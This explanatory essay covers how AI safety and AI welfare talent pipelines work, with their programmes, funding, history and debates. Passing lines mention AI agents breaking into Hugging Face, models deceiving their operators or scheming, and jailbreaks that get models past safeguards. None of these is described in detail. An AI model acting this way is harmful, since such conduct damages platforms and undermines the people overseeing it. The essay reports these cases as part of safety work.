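# Training people in advance for AI safety and AI welfare

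## What a talent pipeline is and how large these ones are

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. A safety researcher might test whether a model will deceive its operators. AI welfare is the study of whether such systems could have interests that matter morally and, if so, how to treat them. A welfare researcher might ask whether a chatbot's reports of distress are evidence of anything. In both fields, non-profits, companies and philanthropic funders recruit and train newcomers instead of waiting for universities to supply them.

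A talent pipeline is the sequence of steps by which people enter a field, from first contact to a full-time job. Field-building is work that enlarges or improves a field, such as teaching an evening course on AI risk, rather than doing the field's own research or policy work. Funders often call it capacity-building. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also counts shared offices, podcasts and grantmaking as field-building, so the spending figures cover a good deal besides teaching.

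### Why train people before anyone needs them

Learning to do useful work in AI safety takes months of study and supervised practice, and sometimes years. A new law, a laboratory's decision to release a model, or a security breach can come at any time, and whoever has to deal with it must rely on people who are already trained.

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in outside organisations, including Redwood Research, to analyse the breach. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still finances it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety field-building. Nobody could have founded and staffed an organisation like Redwood in the weeks after the break-in.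 In a smaller case, a trainee at Anthropic worked out how to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of the protections Anthropic requires for its more capable models.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has made a similar claim about government. He wrote in 2024 that without the funder's AI grantees, "fewer people with AI experience would have been positioned to help" in the response to ChatGPT, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. This is a funder's assessment of its own grants, and nobody knows who else would have helped without them.

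It is less clear than it was how far ahead training has to start. Kairos, a non-profit that runs two of the programmes below, used to estimate that its best participants took one to three years from entering a programme to doing useful work in the field. Kairos (2026) now estimates five to nine months. The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top 10% in one programme and the top 30% in the other, so it isn't much of a guide to how long an average participant takes. Kairos attributes the change mostly to urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to enter the field.

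### Terms for judging a programme

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is harder to measure than the number of graduates. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses raised those 1,000 people's chance of joining the field by about 10 percentage points each, the counterfactual impact is about 100 careers. The 10-point figure is an assumption, and the estimate rises or falls in proportion to it.

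A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from whom a programme admits rather than from what it does with them. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But people apply to MATS because they already want that kind of work, and some would have found it without the fellowship.

Displacement occurs when a programme's graduate takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. The hire then adds nothing to the employer's output.

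Three more terms describe what is holding a field or an organisation back. A talent-constrained one lacks suitable people. Coefficient Giving (2026), for example, expected to make around $1 billion in grants that year across AI safety and biological catastrophes, and called people its biggest bottleneck. A funding-constrained one lacks money, like a bootcamp that has teachers and good applicants but can't pay to house them. An absorption-constrained one lacks jobs or supervisors for the people available. The Horizon Institute for Public Service describes something close to this in its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* (2026), which names staff capacity as the main obstacle to training and placing more fellows in US policy jobs. Fixing one shortage can worsen another. For example, a new course eases a shortage of talent but leaves more people waiting for supervisors.

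### The steps of the AI safety pipeline

Few people go through every stage, and the order isn't fixed. MATS and Anthropic both accept applicants with no background in machine learning. Still, people do move from one programme to another, and a fairly typical path would run as follows.

A talent pipeline often begins at a university, in a student group that reads papers and invites speakers. Pathfinder supports the students who run such groups. Kairos took over this funding from Open Philanthropy in 2025. It pairs each organiser with a more experienced one, and the two have regular calls and draft the group's budget together.

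The next stage is an introductory course, such as BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The course has five units, each with three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour video discussion among about eight participants and a facilitator. BlueDot does not select participants on their CVs. Participants receive a certificate, and the course is meant to help them decide which problems they want to work on.

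ARENA (2026) is a bootcamp that teaches engineering to about 30 people in London. They spend most early days programming in pairs. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, they build and train a small language model and study how to interpret its internal workings. They then study reinforcement learning (training by reward), and after that they learn to write tests for models. Entry requires a coding assessment and an interview.

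The next stage is research under a mentor, an established researcher or practitioner who supervises the newcomer's project. Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time, remote programme of this kind. Mentors post projects (more than 130 in spring 2026), and applicants choose which to apply for. The mentor gets an assistant, and the newcomer gets work to show, including at SPAR's final Demo Day, which safety organisations attend.

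MATS is a full-time fellowship (a fixed-term, usually funded programme of work under a mentor). It runs mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups. The advertised length is three months, but about three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so most fellows spend nine to fifteen months in MATS.

The Anthropic Fellows Program uses the same arrangement, but a company runs it. Staff pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the work with their mentor. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The programme also serves as a recruiting channel, since over 35% of past fellows then joined Anthropic full-time.

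The Horizon Fellowship prepares people for policy work. It starts with part-time remote training from January to March, which Opportunity Desk (2026) describes as covering how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing. Horizon then matches each fellow with a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank in Washington, where the fellow does the office's ordinary work.

| Step | Programme | Run by | Length | Pay | What the participant produces |
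|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Pathfinder | Kairos | One semester | $500 to start the group, then a budget; stipends for some graduate students | A working student group |
| Introductory course | AGI Strategy | BlueDot Impact | 25 hours, over 5 days or 5 weeks | None; the course is free | Written exercises |
| Bootcamp | ARENA 9.0 | ARENA | 4–5 weeks | No stipend; free travel, housing and meals | A one-week research project |
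| Part-time research | SPAR | Kairos | 3 months, usually 5–20 hours a week | – | A research project |
| Full-time fellowship | MATS, Winter 2027 | MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | A research project |
| Company fellowship | Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 a week | A public output, usually a paper |
| Government placement | Horizon Fellowship | Horizon Institute for Public Service | 1–2 years | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows (2026 cohort) | Policy work in a full-time job |

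BlueDot's course and ARENA pay participants nothing. Someone with a job can fit the course into the evenings, and perhaps a SPAR project too, since those can take as little as five hours a week, but ARENA means a month or more without income. The full-time fellowships pay well. The weekly stipend listed on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS pays, though MATS adds room and board. It is also well above what a newcomer would earn by choosing a government post through Horizon over research at a company, since the salary in the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025) works out at about $9,400 a month.

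### How many people and how much money

80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The most detailed tally, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (one equivalent is one person's full working week). About 600 were in technical research on AI systems, and 500 were in governance, policy, advocacy and similar work. The corresponding estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research.

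The tally covers staff at 68 active technical organisations and 45 others that focus on AI safety or contribute substantially to it. Its compiler found them by web search and with an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website, guessing the relevant share for institutes with broader interests. The tally omits safety researchers in ordinary university departments and several Chinese institutes. Readers who worked at two of the listed organisations disputed their entries. They said that a Berkeley centre listed with 10 technical staff had about 18, and that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed at a Cambridge centre did relevant work. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The total is probably right to within a factor of two, and most of its critics thought it was too low.

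Even so, the September 2025 figures are hard to square with the programmes' own numbers. If nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students hold full-time AI safety jobs, they would make up almost the entire field as counted then. Some of the discrepancy must come from growth since that count, and the rest presumably comes from a looser definition of an AI safety job. Kairos, applying what it calls a relatively high bar, found around 80 people from all its programmes in full-time roles at core organisations. Placement figures from different programmes therefore cannot be added together or ranked, and some people who attended more than one programme will be counted in several of them.

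80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 tally. Around 300 will join non-research fellowships, although employers say they are short of generalists, the people who run organisations and programmes. Many of the research fellows are part-timers and students who will not look for a job this year, but unless employers grow very fast, most of the rest will not find one in the field.

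Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Asya Bergal, a member of the team. The team's 11 staff make up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity. The $150 million is roughly 15% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes that year. It is also more than $130,000 for each person in the 2025 tally, although the team covers other global catastrophes too, and its grants pay for conferences, journalism and offices as well as training. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours are among its biggest grantees, so much of the public writing on how well field-building works comes from Coefficient or organisations it funds.

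In 2026 Coefficient committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, one of its largest grants for AI safety field-building. That averages $25 million a year, about a sixth of what Coefficient's capacity-building team spent in 2025. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve by the time it announced the grant, and it planned to have eighteen by the end of the year. Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was starting too many things at once, in areas where success is harder to recognise than its staff think.

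Demand has risen even faster. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says that many of the additional applications are weaker, and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly. Many applicants mentioned recent events, including the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, so recruiting explains only part of the increase. The surge also illustrates the timing problem, since people who apply because of an incident in July will finish their training long after the investigation has ended.

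AI welfare is a few years old as a field, with only a few programmes of its own and no agreed count of the people working in it. Some newcomers train through AI safety programmes instead. According to *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos admits organisers of student groups on AI welfare to the fellowship. Anthropic's fellows can choose mentors who work on model welfare.

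## The historical record: how the AI safety community was built

AI safety was once smaller than AI welfare is now. From 2000 to 2004 its oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a system that could keep improving itself without losing humane values. The institute began to grow in 2004, and by early 2013 it had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Surviving blog posts, forum threads and interview notes record its plans for finding people and the complaints about those plans.

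### Recruiting by essay

Yudkowsky's first attempts to recruit failed. He said in 2011 that he had spent a few years trying to get other people involved, then decided that they lacked the background to follow his arguments. He thought few people would choose AI research over a more touching cause unless they understood how badly human intuition handles questions of scale. He believed too few people could reason well about such matters, so he set out to teach others how.

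The blog Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as an outreach project of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Yudkowsky recounts in *Overcoming Bias* that he wrote a daily post on rationality for the blog, which had about 250,000 page views a month, from August 2007 to May 2009. He then moved the posts to a new community site, LessWrong, as its first content.

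The essays were slow to produce researchers. In a forum thread from around the end of 2011, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a critic pointed out that years of blogging had not brought the institute a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Someone who knew the institute's plans confirmed that the blogging had been partly meant for recruiting, and did not dispute the critic's count. This person wrote that talented mathematicians and programmers were showing interest, and some had started doctorates in AI, but there wasn't much of a core team or research programme for them to join. So the institute thought it was short of talent, but it also had limited capacity to take people on.

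Yudkowsky's most effective recruiting tool may have been a Harry Potter novel he wrote for the internet, though he didn't plan it as one. He began it in 2010, partly for fun, when he was stuck on a book about rationality. When someone at MIRI later asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found the institute, the novel was the most common answer.

### The visiting fellows

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on the institute's projects. That December the institute began taking visitors year-round. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009) offered room, board and, if necessary, a flight, but no pay. Anna Salamon, who ran the recruiting, believed that able people were holding back because they underrated themselves, a timidity that she wrote "destroys the world, by failing to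 save it."

Several readers replied that they had held back. They had concluded from an older page on the institute's website, which described the extraordinary programmers a Friendly AI project would need, that everyone else could only donate. Salamon's list of useful traits was much broader. She wanted people who were brilliant at mathematics or philosophy, had experience of management, law, marketing or web design, or could get mundane things done reliably. Employers today would call many of them generalists. Nineteen people had emailed by the time she gave a count, and she apologised for leaving many of the emails unanswered.

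The next summer's advertisement, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, offered stays of a week to three months and listed a tendency to win mathematics competitions as one desired trait. A reader who had taught such students objected that many of them tackle only problems they are confident they can solve. The worry was reasonable, because nobody had yet managed to state the field's main problems precisely.

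Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. Staff described it mostly as a way to bring interesting people into contact with them for a few months. The whole institute spent around $500,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away about 300 times that in 2025.

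The programme was better at recruiting people than at producing research. One of the institute's researchers later admitted that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people, including fellows, to make progress on a list of planned papers. Versions of many of these papers appeared, but very late. The fellows programme in that form ended in March 2011, and a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp" replaced it that summer. The institute then handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

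Karnofsky accepted much of the institute's case about the dangers of AI but declined to recommend the institute. He saw few achievements that would impress an outsider, and he noticed that the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. He suggested that it publish useful inventions in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The staff answered that spreading knowledge of how to build general AI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky went on to help found Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, so his change of mind probably affected the size of the field more than any cohort of visiting fellows did.

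### Mathematicians and workshops

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Bostrom's group at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge could now do the outreach with the prestige of their universities. MIRI lacked researchers, and it thought mathematicians would be the easiest to attract. A mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing anyone's views about AI. Research on strategy was "difficult to purchase" because few people had the knowledge and most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly.

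MIRI invited small groups to work on open problems together at workshops that cost about $5,000 each. This was cheaper than hiring, and MIRI could watch people work before offering them a job.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that five workshops brought in 35 researchers, of whom 15 had a PhD, three were women, and three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. MIRI opened applications in June and received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. By then it had judged 60 of the applicants promising and had 47 still to assess. Of the promising applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of those had been unknown or barely known to MIRI. MIRI expected to hire two of the year's participants.

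Only two of the 35 participants were hired, but the workshops were cheap and some participants became important later. Nate Soares learned enough mathematics to attend by working through textbooks on MIRI's recommended list, and he was MIRI's executive director by mid-2015. Abram Demski wrote up the July 2013 workshop as a participant, and MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists him as staff at a workshop in April 2017. Paul Christiano, whose work had come out of MIRI's early workshops, also participated in 2017, by which time he was at OpenAI. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, where the model evaluator METR began as a project. A count of hires at the end of 2013 would have missed most of this. But all three were mathematically able and already interested, so the workshops may only have sped up their progress.

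The workshops led to less independent research than Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, had hoped. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had few publications, and he wanted people with more experience who would know the related literature. Established researchers complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough or not clearly explained.

He also wrote that people who could run an organisation were easier to find than people who could do the research. MIRI ended 2013 with four operations staff and one researcher. The forum user guneyulasturker reports a common view that the pipeline has since become over-optimised for researchers. Focusing on researchers made sense in 2013 because MIRI could not find enough of them.

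### Bostrom's institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg, who worked there, writes in his history of the institute that money was short in its early years. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant work to pay the bills, including a European project on the ethics of human enhancement. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, so the need to satisfy other academics also affected hiring. Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

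The turn to AI came almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. The manuscript became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Both came from a community that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had done much to assemble. Armstrong had attended one of its workshops in 2010, and Dewey was one of its research associates.

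The institute later ran a Research Scholars Programme, which gave people time to explore the field before settling on a topic. Ten scholars left the programme in the first group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, one went to a research centre on emerging technology, another went to Oxford's new institute for ethics in AI, and another stayed on to help lead the biotechnology team.

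Being part of a university eventually led to the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute.

### Puerto Rico and the first large grants

By 2014 AI safety had a bestseller and a couple of small institutes, but few established AI researchers were involved. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others had founded, tried to change that by inviting them to a conference. About 80 people met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, including AI researchers, company leaders, economists and lawyers. *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015) reports that by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust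 and beneficial.

Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The institute received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July announced $7 million for 37 teams, an average of about $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy contributed some of the money. The recipients included the senior computer scientists Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, whereas MIRI had found three people with faculty posts in a year of workshops.

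Conn worked for the organiser, and signing a letter takes almost no effort, so the applications are better evidence. Hundreds of researchers who could have ignored the subject wrote proposals about it, though some of them may have been describing their existing work in the terms the grants required. Still, in only six months the grants reached people who would never have moved into a house in Santa Clara. They did less for newcomers, because applicants already needed a research post.

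### Student groups, courses and fellowships

Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, gave AI safety a supply of newcomers. Its groups already had members who were ready to change careers, whereas Yudkowsky had written for years before he had an audience. 80,000 Hours started in Oxford in 2011 as part of the movement. Its founders thought many talented graduates wanted to do good but few had sound advice on which careers would do the most. Student groups spread similar ideas to other universities. According to Conn, Tegmark spoke to the effective altruism groups at Harvard and MIT in 2015. That July, Musk, Bostrom, Soares and the computer scientist Stuart Russell shared a panel at the movement's conference at Google.

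The programmes that followed each addressed a narrower shortage. From 2018 Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning, because the field had few people with that background. Volunteers started AI Safety Camp the same year. It put newcomers into small teams to try a research project, which suited people who had no supervisor. In 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals turned a scattered literature into a reading course with weekly discussions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the curriculum, and the course's organisers later created BlueDot Impact. Late that year students at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started MATS, at first called SERI MATS, to provide mentors for people who already knew the arguments.

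Each of these programmes made the next one easier to fill. The reading course made people better applicants for research projects, and having a project to show made them better applicants for MATS. Because the programmes built on each other, it is hard to credit any one of them for the people who finished the sequence.

For part of 2022 the field seemed to have more money than it could spend well. One of its biggest donors was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune and funded organisations, individuals, research and media across AI safety and related causes. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that November, less than a year after the fund had opened. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which brought the field far more public attention than any of its own programmes had.

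### What worked in other fields

By 2017 Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and was studying how other young fields had grown. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) looks fairly closely at bioethics and more quickly at seven other fields: cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom), neoliberal economics, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

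He found that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often worked. In academic fields, funders paid for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. In advocacy, they paid for student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. AI safety's funders had tried almost all of these by 2022.

Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most encouraging case. In 1972 a survey of American medical schools found that none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. New techniques such as heart transplants were raising ethical questions that doctors preferred to avoid, so philosophers and theologians took them up. Foundations paid for institutes where they could work full-time, and one of these, the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. By the time of the government commissions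 and court cases of the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the recognised experts. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course. He estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on this work up to the end of the 1970s.

Henry Manne organised much of the training that brought economics into law. He ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and federal judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. He also set up a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. The judges already held influential positions, so they didn't need to change careers for the training to have an effect. Most AI safety programmes trained people who still had to find a job, which was a slower route.

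The conservative legal movement outside economics did badly at first. Its early law firms relied on local businessmen, who dropped their principles when they conflicted with profit. In 1980, a report for one of the movement's funders criticised the whole approach, and several foundations changed what they funded. The groups they then backed, such as the Federalist Society, a network of law students and lawyers, did much better.

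Cryonics and nanotechnology grew very slowly. In both, advocates sought press attention before doing much technical work and were dismissive of the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by excluding them. According to a cryonicist's history that Muehlhauser treats with caution, cryobiologists passed over colleagues with links to cryonics when making promotions in their professional societies.

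These are weak comparisons, as Muehlhauser says repeatedly. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk and partly because good histories existed, and people seldom write good histories of fields that vanished. Outside bioethics he mostly skimmed the sources. Big business backed neoliberalism, which also had a good deal of luck. Cryonics and nanotechnology may have failed because their central claims are doubtful. Muehlhauser had led MIRI away from popular outreach in 2013, so he was likely to notice cases where early publicity did harm.

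### The community seen from outside

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ask how the community keeps itself going, and they treat the training programmes as part of what needs explaining. The researchers, social scientists and computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, examined career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They take an interpretive approach, tracing how ideas about effective altruism and existential risk appear in each setting without trying to measure how many people hold them.

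They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In this account, recruiting and research support each other. For example, a student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, gets career advice from people who take its argument seriously, joins an AI company, and reads safety research on forums that the same community runs. Each step is voluntary, but the student may never meet a well-informed person who rejects the premises. Because members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, the public hears the same assumptions from several kinds of institution, which can look like independent agreement.

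This description fits the path many people took, and the community's own documents support it. Salamon asked for applicants who were "passionate about reducing existential risk". Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that the most useful work came from people who thought of it as Friendly AI research, even though others could study the same mathematics. Both had reasons for selecting people by belief.

The four case studies can't show how far the programmes produce the shared beliefs. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply, so a selection effect would produce the same pattern in forums and papers. Separating the two would require asking participants what they believed before and after a course, or comparing them with rejected applicants. Most fields also train newcomers in their own assumptions, though economics students, for example, can usually find critics of economics at the same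 university.

Ahmed and colleagues say that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims. Critics have drawn on their account. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, cites it while challenging the idea that existential danger is inherent in AI. But a belief can spread through a closely knit community and still be true, so the study is a reason to look for evidence from outside the community.

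### Did the field cut itself off?

A more practical complaint is that AI safety built its own training, funding and publishing, and so lost the checks that universities provide. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes this case at length, although the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Funders, researchers and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers likens work on whether AI systems scheme against their operators to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which committed scientists read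 too much into what they saw.

The community's separation from academia goes back to at least 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, from that year, Muehlhauser said the institute put little effort into mainstream journals partly because more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts or Bostrom's drafts than read the journals. In the forum thread about rigour, even a defender of the institute conceded that it had no PhDs on its staff and was poorly integrated with academia. The philosopher David Chalmers reportedly thought the institute's decision theory was a major advance and was frustrated that nobody had explained it properly to academics in the field.

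Researchers have several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Reviewers are overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, said that university computer science isn't structured to support work on the largest models. The talent pool was also small for so long that people in it could hardly avoid knowing one another.

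It is also unclear whether the field rejected academia or was rejected by it. Most academics regarded the field as "very fringe" until recently, according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the usual reaction to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Bostrom's institute was part of Oxford, and its members spent their early years writing papers that mattered less to them to gain recognition from other academics, but the university still closed it. The 2015 grants, however, show that the field could attract academics when it had money to offer and described the problem in their terms.

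The replies defend the community's publishing habits better than its reliance on people it already knows. A researcher who thinks peer review is too slow can post a paper online and still ask a sceptical professor to read it. But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one common answer, unrelated to speed, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. That answer is also a bad sign for training, since a newcomer with no friends in Berkeley or London is the sort of stranger that Altair found hard to vet. Open applications, which MATS and Anthropic now use, are a partial remedy. When MIRI took open applications in 2013, about half of the promising applicants who came to a workshop were new to the institute, which suggests that the approach works.

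### What caused the growth

In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) gives an explanation in three phases. Before 2016, writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the case that the problem mattered. From about 2016 to 2021, a small group built up skills, organisations and connections, though much of its research may have had little direct use. When AI improved and opportunities opened up from 2022, the field already had the arguments and experienced people, and could take in newcomers quickly. Acelas calls this account naive and asks readers what it is missing.

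The phases are in roughly the right order, though the early documents show more overlap than the phases suggest. The Singularity Institute began recruiting in 2007 and housing fellows in 2009, well before it had a research programme for them, which was inefficient. If Acelas is right that the early case-making mattered, most of its effect came later, once other people had created places to work.

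The bigger omission is the progress of AI itself. Language models improved enormously between 2018 and 2022, and ChatGPT then made AI a subject of everyday conversation. AI safety would probably have grown after that regardless of who had been running courses. Muehlhauser found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort and how much from outside events. In AI safety, the two arrived close together. The first MATS cohort began about a year before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from old blog posts how many applicants to later cohorts came because of MATS and how many because of the news.

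The long record can at least rule out some explanations for the community's growth. Yudkowsky's essays did not quickly fill a research team. Four years after he began posting daily, the institute had still recruited nobody through them. Money doesn't explain the early growth either, because the institute was spending only half a million dollars a year when the community formed around it. Enthusiasm and patient donors weren't enough, since cryonics had both for decades and stayed tiny.

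To go further, a historian needs to compare places where the same events happened but field-building was absent or met different conditions. Bioethics offers something close to this. Robert Baker, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe had the same new medical technologies as the United States, but European medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there became second-tier authorities. In America, the main doctors' association had left medical ethics to each physician's conscience, so outsiders with training could become authorities on it. On this account, the training made a difference because no professional body already held that authority.

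AI safety may have benefited from a similar lack of competition, since most computer scientists ignored the subject until recently. It has no comparison case like Europe, and the closest is the separate community that works on AI ethics and the harms of present-day systems. That community experienced the same advances in AI but had different funders and different ways of training people. We could learn more about what made the two communities grow by comparing them carefully than from another history of AI safety alone.

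## Arguments and models for training people ahead of need

Nobody can observe how AI safety would have developed without MATS or the student groups. So a funder deciding whether to pay for another fellowship, or a researcher considering leaving research to run one, has to estimate what an extra trained person would add. Most of these estimates start from a short argument about recruiting a friend.

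### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal gives the usual version of the argument for recruiting. Suppose someone can spend a little time either on direct work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, or on getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. Recruiting the friend almost doubles the recruiter's lifetime contribution, because it adds a whole second career and takes only a small part of the first.

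The argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easily the recruiter can persuade people of similar ability. Simple arithmetic shows why so many people find it convincing. Spending two months on recruiting an equally able friend with 30 working years ahead is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the friend joining by a little over half a percentage point. If AI will take over the work in five years, the effort has to raise that chance by more than three points. Both thresholds look low, but the calculation leaves out displacement.

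Bergal's evidence that persuasion works comes mostly from what people in the field report about their own careers. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with the work a recruiter gives up, so she relies on her judgement. She thinks that many of the people now joining larger organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead an organisation that recruits and trains others, and would have more impact there. She means the marginal hires, the ones an organisation would have gone without on a slightly smaller budget.

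Bergal put this claim to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. Shlegeris didn't know how many of those hires had the ability, but he thought any who did should strongly consider it. He judged that MATS, which trains researchers, was at least competitive with Redwood, which does research, as a way of getting safety research done. Early on, a rule of thumb against working on MATS would have been bad advice.

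This is some support, since Shlegeris has spent his career on the other option. But anyone looking for an example in 2026 would think of MATS before any programme that had folded. The other people Bergal quotes in support are two colleagues at Coefficient Giving and the chief scientist of Redwood, which Coefficient funds.

### If everyone recruits

The same argument applies to the friend, who could also recruit instead of working, and to everyone the friend recruits. If they all followed it, the field would consist entirely of recruiters. Wildeford accepted the logic of the multiplier but was nervous about effective altruists taking it too far (*EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, 2015).

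Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied in *Why we need more meta* that the movement was spending less than 5% of its resources on such work, so an even split would mean a tenfold increase. He guessed that the best share was 10–20%. He and Wildeford disagreed partly about definitions. Todd counted research into which causes matter most as meta work, whereas Wildeford was mainly worried about people promoting effective altruism in the abstract and hoping that useful projects would follow.

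Diminishing returns to recruiting resolve the puzzle. The first recruiter in a field of researchers can approach all the people who would be easy to persuade, while the hundredth has to look much harder. The multiplier argument can therefore hold for the next person to join a field without being good advice for everybody in it. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work. To work out when each does more good, he built a model that tracks how many people have heard of a movement and how favourably they view it.

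No one has measured what share of AI safety's labour goes into recruiting and training. But research fellows already far outnumber AI safety research jobs, and a recruit who never finds one doesn't add a career to the field. So another general research fellowship would probably do less than the multiplier suggests.

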